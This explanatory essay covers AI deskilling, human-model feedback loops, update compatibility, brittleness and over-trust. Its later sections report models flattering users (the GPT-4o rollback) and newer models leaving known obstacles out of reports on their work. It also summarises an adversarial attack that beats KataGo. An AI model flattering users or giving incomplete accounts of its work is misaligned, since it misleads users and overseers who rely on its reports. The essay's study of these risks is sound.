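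The trials also measured different things. The Polish doctors had AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once doctors no longer expect AI to help. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, and doctors with high detection rates improved faster. An editorial on that study is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, but doctors may improve over three years for many reasons besides AI.

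*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. That is enough to justify a randomised trial, but not to conclude that AI generally erodes doctors' skills.

### What the studies did differently

| Study | Design | What the AI provided | Practice without AI | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
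| Brinkmann and colleagues | Randomised | A solution to watch and copy | On every network, with feedback | Higher scores on new networks |
| Shen and Tamkin | Randomised | Explanations or code on request | As much as the person chose | Lower quiz scores |
| Balepur and colleagues | Randomised | Direct changes to the person's code | Very little | Poorer understanding, similar results on new features |
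| Budzyń and colleagues | Observational | Boxes around possible polyps | Nearly half of examinations | Lower detection rate |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Fixed phases, not randomised | Boxes around possible polyps | None while the program was in use | No clear change |

In the game, people studied a solution and then had to use the idea themselves, whereas in the programming experiments people could use the AI's work without that practice. Giving someone a complete answer therefore seems to stop them from learning when it replaces practice, but not necessarily otherwise.

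The difference between the control groups matters just as much. Players in the all-human populations had nowhere to learn the winning strategy, so the machine could only add to what players knew. The engineers without AI learned Trio by writing code, which is a good way to learn it. Even if AI teaches equally well in both cases, it can therefore seem to teach well when compared with no lesson and poorly when compared with an hour of useful practice.

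*AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a small randomised experiment that compared full answers with more limited help. Seventeen learners used an ordinary chatbot, 18 used an AI tutor that withheld complete solutions, and 19 used the researchers' own system, which also withheld them but let learners run their code and correct it step by step. At the end, everyone had to solve a new problem alone. The researchers' system produced the largest gains, both for learners who started below the median and for those who started above it.

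Both tutors withheld solutions, so that can't be why one did better than the other. The chance to run code and see it fail may have helped, which would fit the role of feedback in the network game. But each condition had only seven to 11 people in each of the two courses, and the researchers were testing their own product.

Feedback may also help explain why the Norwegian beginners kept so little of their gain. From each box around a polyp they had overlooked, they could learn that they had missed something, but not how they should have searched. When both the doctor and the program miss a polyp, the doctor gets no feedback. Practice without AI explains less than one might expect, since the Polish doctors had plenty of it and did worse, while the Norwegian doctors had none during the AI phase and showed no clear loss.

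The studies also show no simple rule for how starting skill affects what people gain from AI. Beginners gained most from the polyp program while it was on, but chess grandmasters also learned from AlphaZero. Prior knowledge may matter mainly because it determines what is left to learn. An endoscopist with 20 years' experience has little to gain from a box around an obvious polyp, but a grandmaster can still learn from a plan that nobody has tried before.

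None of these studies directly measured whether people became better at noticing when the AI was wrong. The debugging questions in Shen and Tamkin's quiz come closest. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) describes a more realistic test of whether people can repair work they have accepted. Beginners had 90 minutes to build a course-scheduling app with AI. The experimenters then switched off the AI and gave them 30 minutes to find and fix a fault that left "ghost courses" in the schedule. But the beginners knew there was a fault, whereas in ordinary work they would first have to suspect one.

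### If the system is always available

One student in Balepur and colleagues' experiment asked why anyone should learn to build a website if AI can do it. Hardly anyone minds that calculators have made people worse at long division. If the polyp-detection program is always on, it might not seem to matter how many polyps a doctor can find without it.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) defend a careful version of this view in a letter with the same title as the Polish study. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and can turn their attention to others, such as inspecting parts of the bowel that are hard to see. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmless as long as people keep the skills they need when automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading". Budzyń and colleagues' data can't show whether the doctors turned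 their attention to anything more useful.

Constant availability solves only the first of those three problems. To see why the others matter, suppose a doctor working alone finds 75% of all polyps. After a year with a program, she would find only 60% by herself. The program finds 95% of common polyps but only 10% of a rare type that was almost absent from its training data. Suppose also that a polyp the program misses is no harder for her to find than any other. Among 1,000 polyps, 20 of them rare, the expected numbers missed are:

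| | Common polyps missed (of 980) | Rare polyps missed (of 20) | All polyps found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone, full skill | 245 | 5.0 | 75.0% |
| Program and doctor with full skill | 12 | 4.5 | 98.3% |
| Program and doctor with reduced skill | 20 | 7.2 | 97.3% |

Although the doctor has lost some skill, she and the program together miss far fewer polyps than she used to miss alone. A hospital would be right to use the program unless a missed rare polyp did about 100 times as much harm as a missed common one. But patients with rare polyps are worse off than if the hospital had never bought the program, because it finds too few of their polyps to make up for those the doctor now overlooks.

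In general, if the program finds a share *a* of some type of polyp and the doctor finds a share *h*, together they miss (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*). A loss of skill therefore adds few missed polyps where the program is strong and most where it is weak. With the figures above, patients are worse off than before for any type of polyp that the program finds less than 37.5% of the time. A calculator is different because it doesn't fail on unusual sums. If it did, people would need to know roughly what the answer should be.

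The calculation may still be too favorable to the program. If doctors get used to waiting for a box, they will search least carefully when none appears, which is when patients depend entirely on them. In another letter on the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that doctors who look for the program's marks instead of polyps risk missing lesions it doesn't detect, especially serrated polyps, which look different from ordinary adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues left sessile serrated lesions out of their detection rate, and they agree that any loss of skill could be greater for these because finding them takes more mental effort.

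The claim is stronger for programmers, who can often ask the AI to repair its own mistake. But they first have to notice the mistake. Anyone would notice that a website fails to load, but a site that occasionally charges a customer twice may look perfect on the programmer's screen.

The loss could also be hard to detect from results alone. In the polyp example, the share of all polyps that the hospital finds would rise from 75% to 97% after it introduced the program, even though the share for the rare type would fall from 75% to 64%. The hospital could calculate these shares only if it knew how many polyps it had missed, and it may learn of a missed one only years later, when the patient returns with cancer.

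## Whether repeated feedback between people and models improves both

If a doctor and a polyp-detection program both miss a polyp, the hospital's records will list that part of the bowel as healthy. A developer who trains the next version of the program on those records teaches it to miss similar polyps. Doctors will then use that version, and their findings will train the one after it. Repeated feedback like this could improve both the doctors and the program over time, or make both worse.

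### Training a model on decisions it has influenced

Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, describe this process mathematically. It repeats four steps:

1. A company releases an AI model that suggests an answer to each problem, such as a diagnosis for each patient.
2. A doctor sees the suggestion and makes the decision.
3. The company treats the doctor's decision as the right answer, because establishing the true one would cost too much.
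4. The company trains the next AI model to match these decisions as closely as possible, and releases it.

The feedback loop never includes the true diagnosis, so an AI model that copied all the doctors' mistakes would get a perfect score in the company's tests. Fusion has a similar loop, because its model learns from experts who have already seen its output.

Suppose an outside observer knew the truth and could give each AI model a quality *u* between 0 and 1. The collaborative characteristic function, Δ(*u*), is the average quality of the decisions people make with the help of a model of quality *u*. Sühr and colleagues write it as

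Δ(*u*) = *u* + δ

where δ is the quality that people add to the model's suggestions, or take away if it is negative. If the next model copies the decisions perfectly, its quality will be Δ(*u*).

On a graph with the model's quality on the horizontal axis and the quality of the decisions on the vertical axis, the two are equal along the 45-degree line. Where the function lies above this line, people improve on the model and the next release is better, while below the line the next release is worse. The points where the function meets the line are stable, because each new model is as good as the last.

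Take two invented clinics. At the northern clinic, the quality of the doctors' decisions is 0.46 + 0.5*u*, and at the southern clinic it is 0.3 + 0.5*u*:

| | Northern model | Northern doctors with model | Southern model | Southern doctors with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Second release | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Third release | 0.87 | 0.895 | 0.65 | 0.625 |
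| Stable point | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The stable point for the northern clinic solves *u* = 0.46 + 0.5*u*, which gives 0.92. The southern clinic starts with a better model, but its doctors often reject good suggestions, and each new model learns from those decisions.

The gap in quality between the model and the doctors shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05 to 0.025 at both clinics. A company that only checks how closely its model matches the doctors could therefore see similar progress at both. To find out whether repeated feedback is making diagnoses better or worse, it needs to know some patients' true diagnoses. If it followed up 400 patients of the southern clinic after the first release, it would find that the model had diagnosed 320 correctly and the doctors 280. Sühr and colleagues recommend such follow-up or confirmation by outside experts. At a minimum, they recommend training only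 on decisions that the company has good reason to trust.

Each clinic has only one stable point, so it would end up there whatever model it started with. Other functions cross the line several times. Suppose one crosses at 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and is below the line just before 0.75 and above it just after. If the first model's quality were 0.74, quality would then fall to 0.60, but if it were 0.76, quality would rise to 0.90. A small improvement before the first release could therefore matter more than anything the company did later.

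Real models don't copy decisions perfectly. If each new model at the northern clinic were 0.05 worse than the decisions it learned from, the model would settle at 0.82 and the doctors at 0.87. A new model could also be better than those decisions, for example if training on many doctors' judgements averaged out their random mistakes.

### The knapsack experiment

Sühr and colleagues estimated the function for the knapsack problem, a puzzle whose best answer a computer can calculate. A player sees 18 items with different weights and values and has to pack the most valuable selection that stays under a weight limit. The researchers measured quality as the selection's value divided by the highest possible value. They had 1,408 people solve 10 problems each, then excluded 119 of them, mostly for reloading the page or using the back button, which left 1,289 for the analysis.

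Some people worked without a model and earned a bonus of 0, 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point they scored above 70%. The bonus had no detectable effect, and the group averages all lay between 88.6% and 90%. Others, all with the 10-pence bonus, saw suggestions from one of six models. People scored 89.4% with the weakest model, which scored 72% alone, and with the strongest, which scored 92% alone, they scored 92.6%, an improvement that could be due to chance. Sühr and colleagues therefore put the stable point at about 92% of the best possible value.

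Linear interpolation between these two results suggests that a company that started with the weakest model would reach 89% after one round and 92% after two. But people who had the same bonus and no model scored 90.9%, so the whole feedback loop would add less than two percentage points to what people achieve alone. Most of the apparent improvement comes from people largely disregarding a bad model.

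People also sometimes submitted the worse of two selections, their own or the model's, even though they could see the value of both. Always submitting the better one would have raised the stable point. Higher pay might have encouraged this, as it encouraged people to check the AI's answers in the maze experiments, but the researchers varied the bonus only for people who had no model.

To save time and money, the researchers trained all six models on the best solutions and tested them at the same time. They did not run the actual loop, in which each model would be trained on the answers people gave with the previous model's help. A model that imitates people would probably share more of their mistakes, and people would find those harder to correct, so the true stable point could be lower than 92%. The experiment also measured the quality of joint decisions, so it can't show whether people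 became better at the puzzle themselves.

### Loops that find a better answer

Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, tested a feedback loop between people and a machine. Each participant moved a computer mouse to keep a circle on the screen as small as possible. The circle's size depended on the mouse's position and on a number that the machine controlled, and it was smallest when both had their ideal values. The participant could see the circle, but the machine had no information about its size and could only record what the participant did.

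In the simplest version, each round had two ten-second trials. In one, the machine held its number still and recorded where the person put the mouse. In the other, it changed its number as the mouse moved, so the person could pull the number towards its ideal value. The machine then adopted the number it had ended up with. If the ideal value is 0 and the machine starts at 0.6 with its guess about the mouse already right, the person's best response brings the number to 0.3 after one round and 0.15 after two.

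With 80 people and ten rounds each, the machine's number quickly approached the ideal from all eight starting points. Three more complicated versions, with 20 people each, gave similar results. This loop works because the person sees immediately whether things have improved, which the doctors in Sühr and colleagues' model can't do. The task is also very simple, and the experimenters chose the ideal. Isa and colleagues hope to use the method for devices such as exoskeletons, where the wearer's body determines which setting takes the least energy.

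A robot may have information that the person lacks. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) gives the example of a person and a robot carrying a table through a door. The work goes better if the robot faces the door, because its sensor can then detect the way through. A person who doesn't know this may want to turn the table around. The team uses the worse method if the robot always gives in, but the person may stop trusting the robot if it never does.

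The bounded-memory adaptation model assumes that people respond only to the last few steps of the interaction. When the two partners disagree, the person switches to the robot's method with a probability α, called adaptability, and otherwise keeps to their own. The robot estimates α from what the person does. Suppose it starts with five equally likely values: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Its estimate of the chance that the person will switch is then 50%. If the person insists on their own method, the estimate falls to 25%, and if they insist again, to 17%. At some point the expected benefit of the better method no longer justifies the disagreement, and the robot switches to the person's method.

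In an online test with a simulated table, 57% of people who worked with the adaptive robot switched to the better method, compared with 26% of those whose robot had learned their preferences by swapping roles with them. People also rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than one that never switched to their method.

A pilot version used a memory of only one step, and in 23% of cases the person and the robot kept switching to each other's method at the same time, like two pedestrians who step aside in the same direction. If neither partner keeps track of what the other has just done, having both adapt can therefore be worse than having only one adapt. A memory of three steps described people's behaviour in this task well.

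Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, tested the idea again with a real robot arm and 51 people. Each person chose one of two bottles for the arm to pick up first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better choice. The robot received a reward of 11 for the better bottle or 10 for the other, minus 0.32 for each step of disagreement, so three steps of disagreement cancelled nearly all the benefit of insisting on the better bottle.

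By the last of three attempts, nine of the 16 people with the adaptive robot had switched to the better bottle. When the robot followed the person's wishes, 15 of 17 people kept to the worse bottle every time. People trusted these two robots about equally. A third robot, which always went for the better bottle whatever the person wanted, got the best results, but people trusted it less. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), an overview, reports that mutual adaptation also did better than one-way adaptation when people and robots passed each other in a corridor.

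These experiments show that a robot can improve a team's choices without losing people's trust, but they show less about learning. The robot learned how stubborn its partner was, which wouldn't count under the strict definition of mutual learning, and people could switch to the other method without understanding why it was better. A further study, in which 43 people carried the table repeatedly, did not find the growth in trust and adaptation that the researchers had expected.

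The method also assumes that the robot has correct information about which choice is better. If that information is wrong, the method would steer flexible people towards a worse choice, and they might trust the robot just as much.

### How a small bias grows

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied a feedback loop in which neither the people nor the AI had better information. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these judgements, and it classified groups as "more sad" 65% of the time.

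The network exaggerated the bias because people's judgements were inconsistent. People were right only 63% of the time, so the faces alone did not predict their answers well. When a network can't predict an answer from an image, its best guess is the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training on two artificial sets of answers, both with 53% "more sad". The network's bias stayed at three percentage points when the answers were otherwise accurate, but it called every group sad when the answers were random.

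A new set of people then worked with the biased network. They judged each group of faces, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. Before this phase, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the network, their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% in the last block of trials. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for that group of faces, so they had learned the bias and weren't just copying.

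When the researchers replaced the network with people who had studied the first group's judgements, the bias did not grow at either stage. Participants also changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI, compared with 11% with a person. In another version, the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's, and the share of "more sad" judgements rose to only 55% in the last block. The network's stronger bias and people's respect for AI therefore both seem to contribute to the growth in bias.

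Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but they followed the loop only from people to a network and on to new people, without training a second network on the new people's judgements. Those judgements were more biased than the original ones, so a second network might well be worse than the first unless people found a way to check the answers. The experiment also made bias unusually likely, because the faces vanished after half a second and people could hardly verify their impressions.

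The same process can also improve people's judgement. In another experiment, 120 people estimated the percentage of dots moving right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points after they worked with an accurate algorithm. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points pushed their estimates up by about two points. In relative terms the two algorithms influenced people equally, but people believed that the accurate one had influenced them more, so they had less reason to correct for the biased one.

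The researchers found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. After seeing such pictures, people more often picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager, while people who had seen abstract patterns did not.

### Models trained on approval

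A company can also train a model on people's ratings of its answers. This feedback loop has a different weakness, because people may give high ratings to answers that please them. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy.

Suppose people answer 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. They approve 90% of a model's answers that agree with theirs and 60% of those that don't. A model that is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of theirs, agrees with them on 66% of the questions and gets approval for about 80% of its answers. A model that always agrees with them is right only 70% of the time but gets approval for 90% of its answers. Training on approval therefore favours the less accurate model, unless people find out the right answers before they rate the model's.

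In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had become far too flattering. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Users in a small trial before the release had seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt it was slightly off.

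OpenAI could reverse the update quickly because the change was sudden and many users complained. A slower drift towards flattery would be harder to notice, particularly if people like it. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises 2026 research by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic answers were common across leading models. Such answers could make people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, but they also made people trust the AI more, prefer it and depend on it.

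This lets the loop continue, because the answers that harm people's judgement also earn better ratings. In Kongsilp's experiments, simulated customers who thanked an assistant for failed work had the same effect on its training. Companies therefore can't rely on satisfied users to tell them when something has gone wrong. But the ratings don't prove that later models have become more flattering, because companies can train against flattery as well as for it.

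### When a better model makes a worse team

An update that makes a model more accurate can still harm the people who use it. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned she can trust it with elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes about elderly patients.

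Suppose she has 1,000 patients. The old version makes 50 mistakes, all about younger patients. She checks the predictions for younger patients herself and catches 80% of the mistakes, so 10 get through. The new version makes only 20 mistakes, but all of them are about elderly patients, whose predictions she no longer checks, so all 20 get through. The update makes the system more accurate but doubles the number of mistakes that affect patients.

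Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which online workers and an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. A worker who accepted Marvin's answer earned four cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. A worker could instead have a computer find the right answer, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its answer also earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

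After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed mistakes, so Marvin might still fail on small blue squares but now get large ones right. These teams did better than teams without an update. For other workers, the update also introduced mistakes on objects that Marvin used to get right, and these teams did worse than if Marvin had not been updated.

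The payments help explain why. A worker who knew exactly where Marvin failed would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. That adds up to 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects, and accepting a single unexpected mistake would erase that gain. The penalties were set high to imitate work where mistakes are serious. With smaller penalties, a more accurate update would more often be worth the confusion.

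Bansal and colleagues define an update's compatibility score as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained simple models to predict repeat offending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training sets made the models more accurate, but the compatibility scores ranged from only 40% to 76%.

A high score doesn't guarantee that an update is safe either. In the example of the 1,000 patients, the old version was right on 950 and the new one is still right on 930 of those, which gives a score of 98%. The update is still harmful because all the new mistakes are in cases the doctor doesn't check. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define compatibility with a particular user's mental model, which requires the new version to be right in every case where the user trusted the old version and it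 was right.

Developers can make updates more compatible by adding a penalty to the loss:

L_c = L + λ × D

Here L is the ordinary loss, and D is the same loss counted only on cases the old version got right. With λ = 1, a mistake on one of those cases counts twice. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility clearly reduced accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user, which in one test improved the trade-off by about 4% to about 60%, depending on the user.

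Incompatible updates could also disturb the loop that Sühr and colleagues describe. Their function assumes that the quality of people's decisions depends on the current model, but people also bring habits they formed with the previous one. After a confusing update, they may make worse decisions for several weeks until they learn where the new version fails. If the company trains its next model on decisions from those weeks, that model will learn the mistakes people made while adjusting.

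## Whether more capable systems make over-trust less dangerous

The doctor's updated system made fewer mistakes, but more of them reached patients. This example bears on a wider disagreement about progress in AI. Some people expect better systems to do less harm, even if users trust them too much, because the systems are wrong less often. Others expect users to stop checking once they rarely find a mistake. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to see, so more of them could get through and take people by surprise.

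### Counting the errors that nobody catches

Suppose an accountant's AI assistant books 1,000 invoices and gets 10% of them wrong. The accountant catches 60 of the 100 errors, so 40 stay in the books. A new version gets only 5% wrong, but by now she hardly checks its work and catches only five of the 50 errors. That leaves 45 errors in the books, five more than before, even though the assistant makes half as many.

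In general, if a system gets a share *e* of its answers wrong and people catch a share *d* of those errors, the share of answers with an undetected error is *e* × (1 − *d*). The accountant can therefore work out how many errors she has to catch for a new version to do no worse than the old one:

| Error rate | Errors in 1,000 invoices | Share she must catch to leave no more than 40 |
|---|---|---|
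| 10% | 100 | 60% |
| 8% | 80 | 50% |
| 5% | 50 | 20% |
| 4% | 40 | 0% |
| 2% | 20 | 0% |

The new version does better at any error rate below 4%, even if she never checks anything. Over-trust can cancel out an improvement only while the error rate is between 4% and 10%, which strengthens the optimists' case if systems pass through that range quickly.

But errors also differ in how long they take to fix. Suppose each of the old version's 40 undetected errors takes half an hour, for a total of 20 hours. A third version gets 3% of invoices wrong and nobody checks it, so 30 errors remain. If 25 of them take half an hour each and the other five are payments to a fake supplier that take five hours each, the total is 37.5 hours. The third version is safer than the old one only if its undetected errors take an average of less than 40 minutes to fix.

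A more capable system's remaining errors aren't necessarily more expensive. But a firm that is pleased with its assistant may give it more invoices to handle, or larger ones, which raises the cost of each error. If the assistant gets 3% of invoices wrong and nobody checks its work, going from 1,000 invoices to 2,000 raises the number of errors from 30 to 60. Whether the firm is worse off depends on how many mistakes people used to make on the additional 1,000.

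### Brittleness from expert systems to Go

The arithmetic uses a fixed error rate, but a brittle system's error rate rises sharply when the cases change. AI systems have had this weakness for decades, though its causes have changed.

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s applied rules that programmers had collected from specialists. One, MYCIN, recommended antibiotics for bacterial infections and did well within its field. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, pointed out in 1984 that MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else for a patient with cholera. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die long before the treatment ended. MYCIN's rules didn't cover this danger, which a doctor would know about.

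Image classifiers learn from examples, and they can learn the wrong thing from them. Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona showed in 2018 that classifiers that recognised cows in a pasture could miss them on a beach, because cows in the training pictures usually stood on grass. The hospital label on the X-rays would mislead a classifier in the same way.

A system that is far better than any human can still have such failures. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, by drawing KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. The weakness persisted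 even after developers trained KataGo against the attack.

The KataGo result supports arguments on both sides. KataGo still beats everyone in ordinary games, and its opponents had to search for the weakness, so someone who trusts its moves will rarely suffer for it. But people could not have predicted its blunders from its skill, and a fraudster who wants to get a fake invoice past an assistant has a strong motive to search for similar weaknesses.

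### Rewording and unfamiliar work in 2026

A simple test of brittleness is to reword a question without changing its answer. *Magenta* (2026), which presents a system that connects language models to the proof checker Lean, includes such a test on problems from AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition. Rewording lowered the accuracy of a large model, K2-Horizon-375B, from 90.0% to 86.7%, and that of a much smaller one from 80.0% to 70.0%. The competition has 30 problems a year, so the drops amount to one problem for the large model and three for the smaller one. With the proof checker, both models solved every problem in either wording. Changing the numbers as well, so that the answers change, would be a harder test.

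*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable effect of rewording on four models' answers to 262 questions about what to protect first, such as a watercolour or a dog in a raincoat when it starts to rain. Those questions have no correct answer, so the result is about the consistency of the models' choices, not their accuracy. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score a robot's behaviour from images, and concluded that accuracy and stability under rewording are distinct. Models trained specifically for this task were more stable than general-purpose ones.

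Unfamiliar kinds of work seem to cause models more trouble than unfamiliar wording. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, added more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because developers can most easily train models by trial and error on work whose results a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics.

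Good results on general tests give an employer little evidence that a system can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capability.

Success also varies sharply between jobs that look alike. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone on the company's research succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved code for running finished models. A researcher whose agent has monitored her training runs for weeks without trouble might well let it launch the next one, but she would be wrong to expect the same reliability.

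### Long tasks

METR also measures how success falls as tasks get longer. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance. Neither measures how long a model can work unattended.

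For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon is at least 16 hours. The 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A comment by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
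| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5.2 |

The 50% and 80% time horizons both grew about sevenfold from GPT-5 to Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is therefore much more reliable on a task of any given length, which supports the view that more capable systems make over-trust less dangerous. But the ratio between the two horizons hardly changed, so someone who wants an 80% success rate still has to choose tasks about a fifth as long as those the model completes half the time. The tasks with success rates between 50% and 80% used to take up to about two hours, and now include much of what a professional does in a day or two.

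Even 80% is a low standard for work that nobody checks. A rough extrapolation from these two points on Mythos Preview's curve gives a 96% success rate, the level at which the accountant could stop checking, on tasks of about 22 minutes, and 99% on tasks of about four minutes. Both times would be shorter if the model's 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

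METR also cautions that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks behind these figures. Most of those tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR notes that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, and someone who knows it would often be faster.

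Newer figures are higher and less certain. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. In the title of METR's own update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Two reanalyses suggest how far estimates of AI time horizons can be trusted. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Going from three-minute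 to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Results from ordinary work are lower than METR's. OpenAI estimates that its agents' unaided success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The commentator Ramez Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His figure for OpenAI allows for vague instructions and broken tools. Part of the gap is expected, because these companies' researchers know their own projects and METR's human testers did not. Still, the agents fail at more than half of the longer tasks, so the argument that errors are too rare to matter doesn't yet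 apply to those tasks.

Those failures are more dangerous when nobody notices them. An agent that stops and reports that it couldn't launch a training run wastes some time but misleads nobody. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that these two newer models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This is direct evidence that a newer model's failures can be harder to see, though it doesn't show how often users miss them.

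### Whether people can predict the failures

METR found that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% horizon does not mean that the model has an even chance of success on every task of that length. A person who could recognise the tasks on which it always failed would avoid a large share of its failures by doing those tasks herself.

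People's ideas about where a model will fail are consistent but often wrong. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples, across 79 kinds of task, in which people saw a model get some questions right or wrong and then judged where else it would succeed. The judgements were regular enough for a program to predict, but the models' actual successes didn't follow the same patterns. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

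A more capable model can make over-trust more dangerous because people choose different questions for different models. When mistakes would be serious, they use a weak model only for questions they consider very easy. But after seeing a strong model solve a hard equation, they may assume it can also count the words in a paragraph, since a person who could solve the equation could also count the words. GPT-4 is an old model and newer ones make fewer such mistakes, so the effect may have shrunk. People who use one model for months may also learn more about it than the study's participants could.

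Teaching people where a model fails helps somewhat. Earlier attempts had brought little benefit, so in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) first checked whether the model's errors followed patterns that could be taught. They grouped the questions in two datasets by their existing labels and found sizeable groups on which the model was often wrong. People who learned these patterns became better at anticipating the model's errors, but the joint accuracy of people and model showed no such improvement, possibly because someone who suspects an answer is wrong may still not know the right one. Developers also need better ways to discover the patterns automatically.

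Accurate expectations seem to help when people can act on them. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites a study of a game in which players who judged their AI partner's abilities more accurately won more often. It also cites evidence that users of one assistant expected it to follow fixed rules, which would make its failures seem more predictable than they are.

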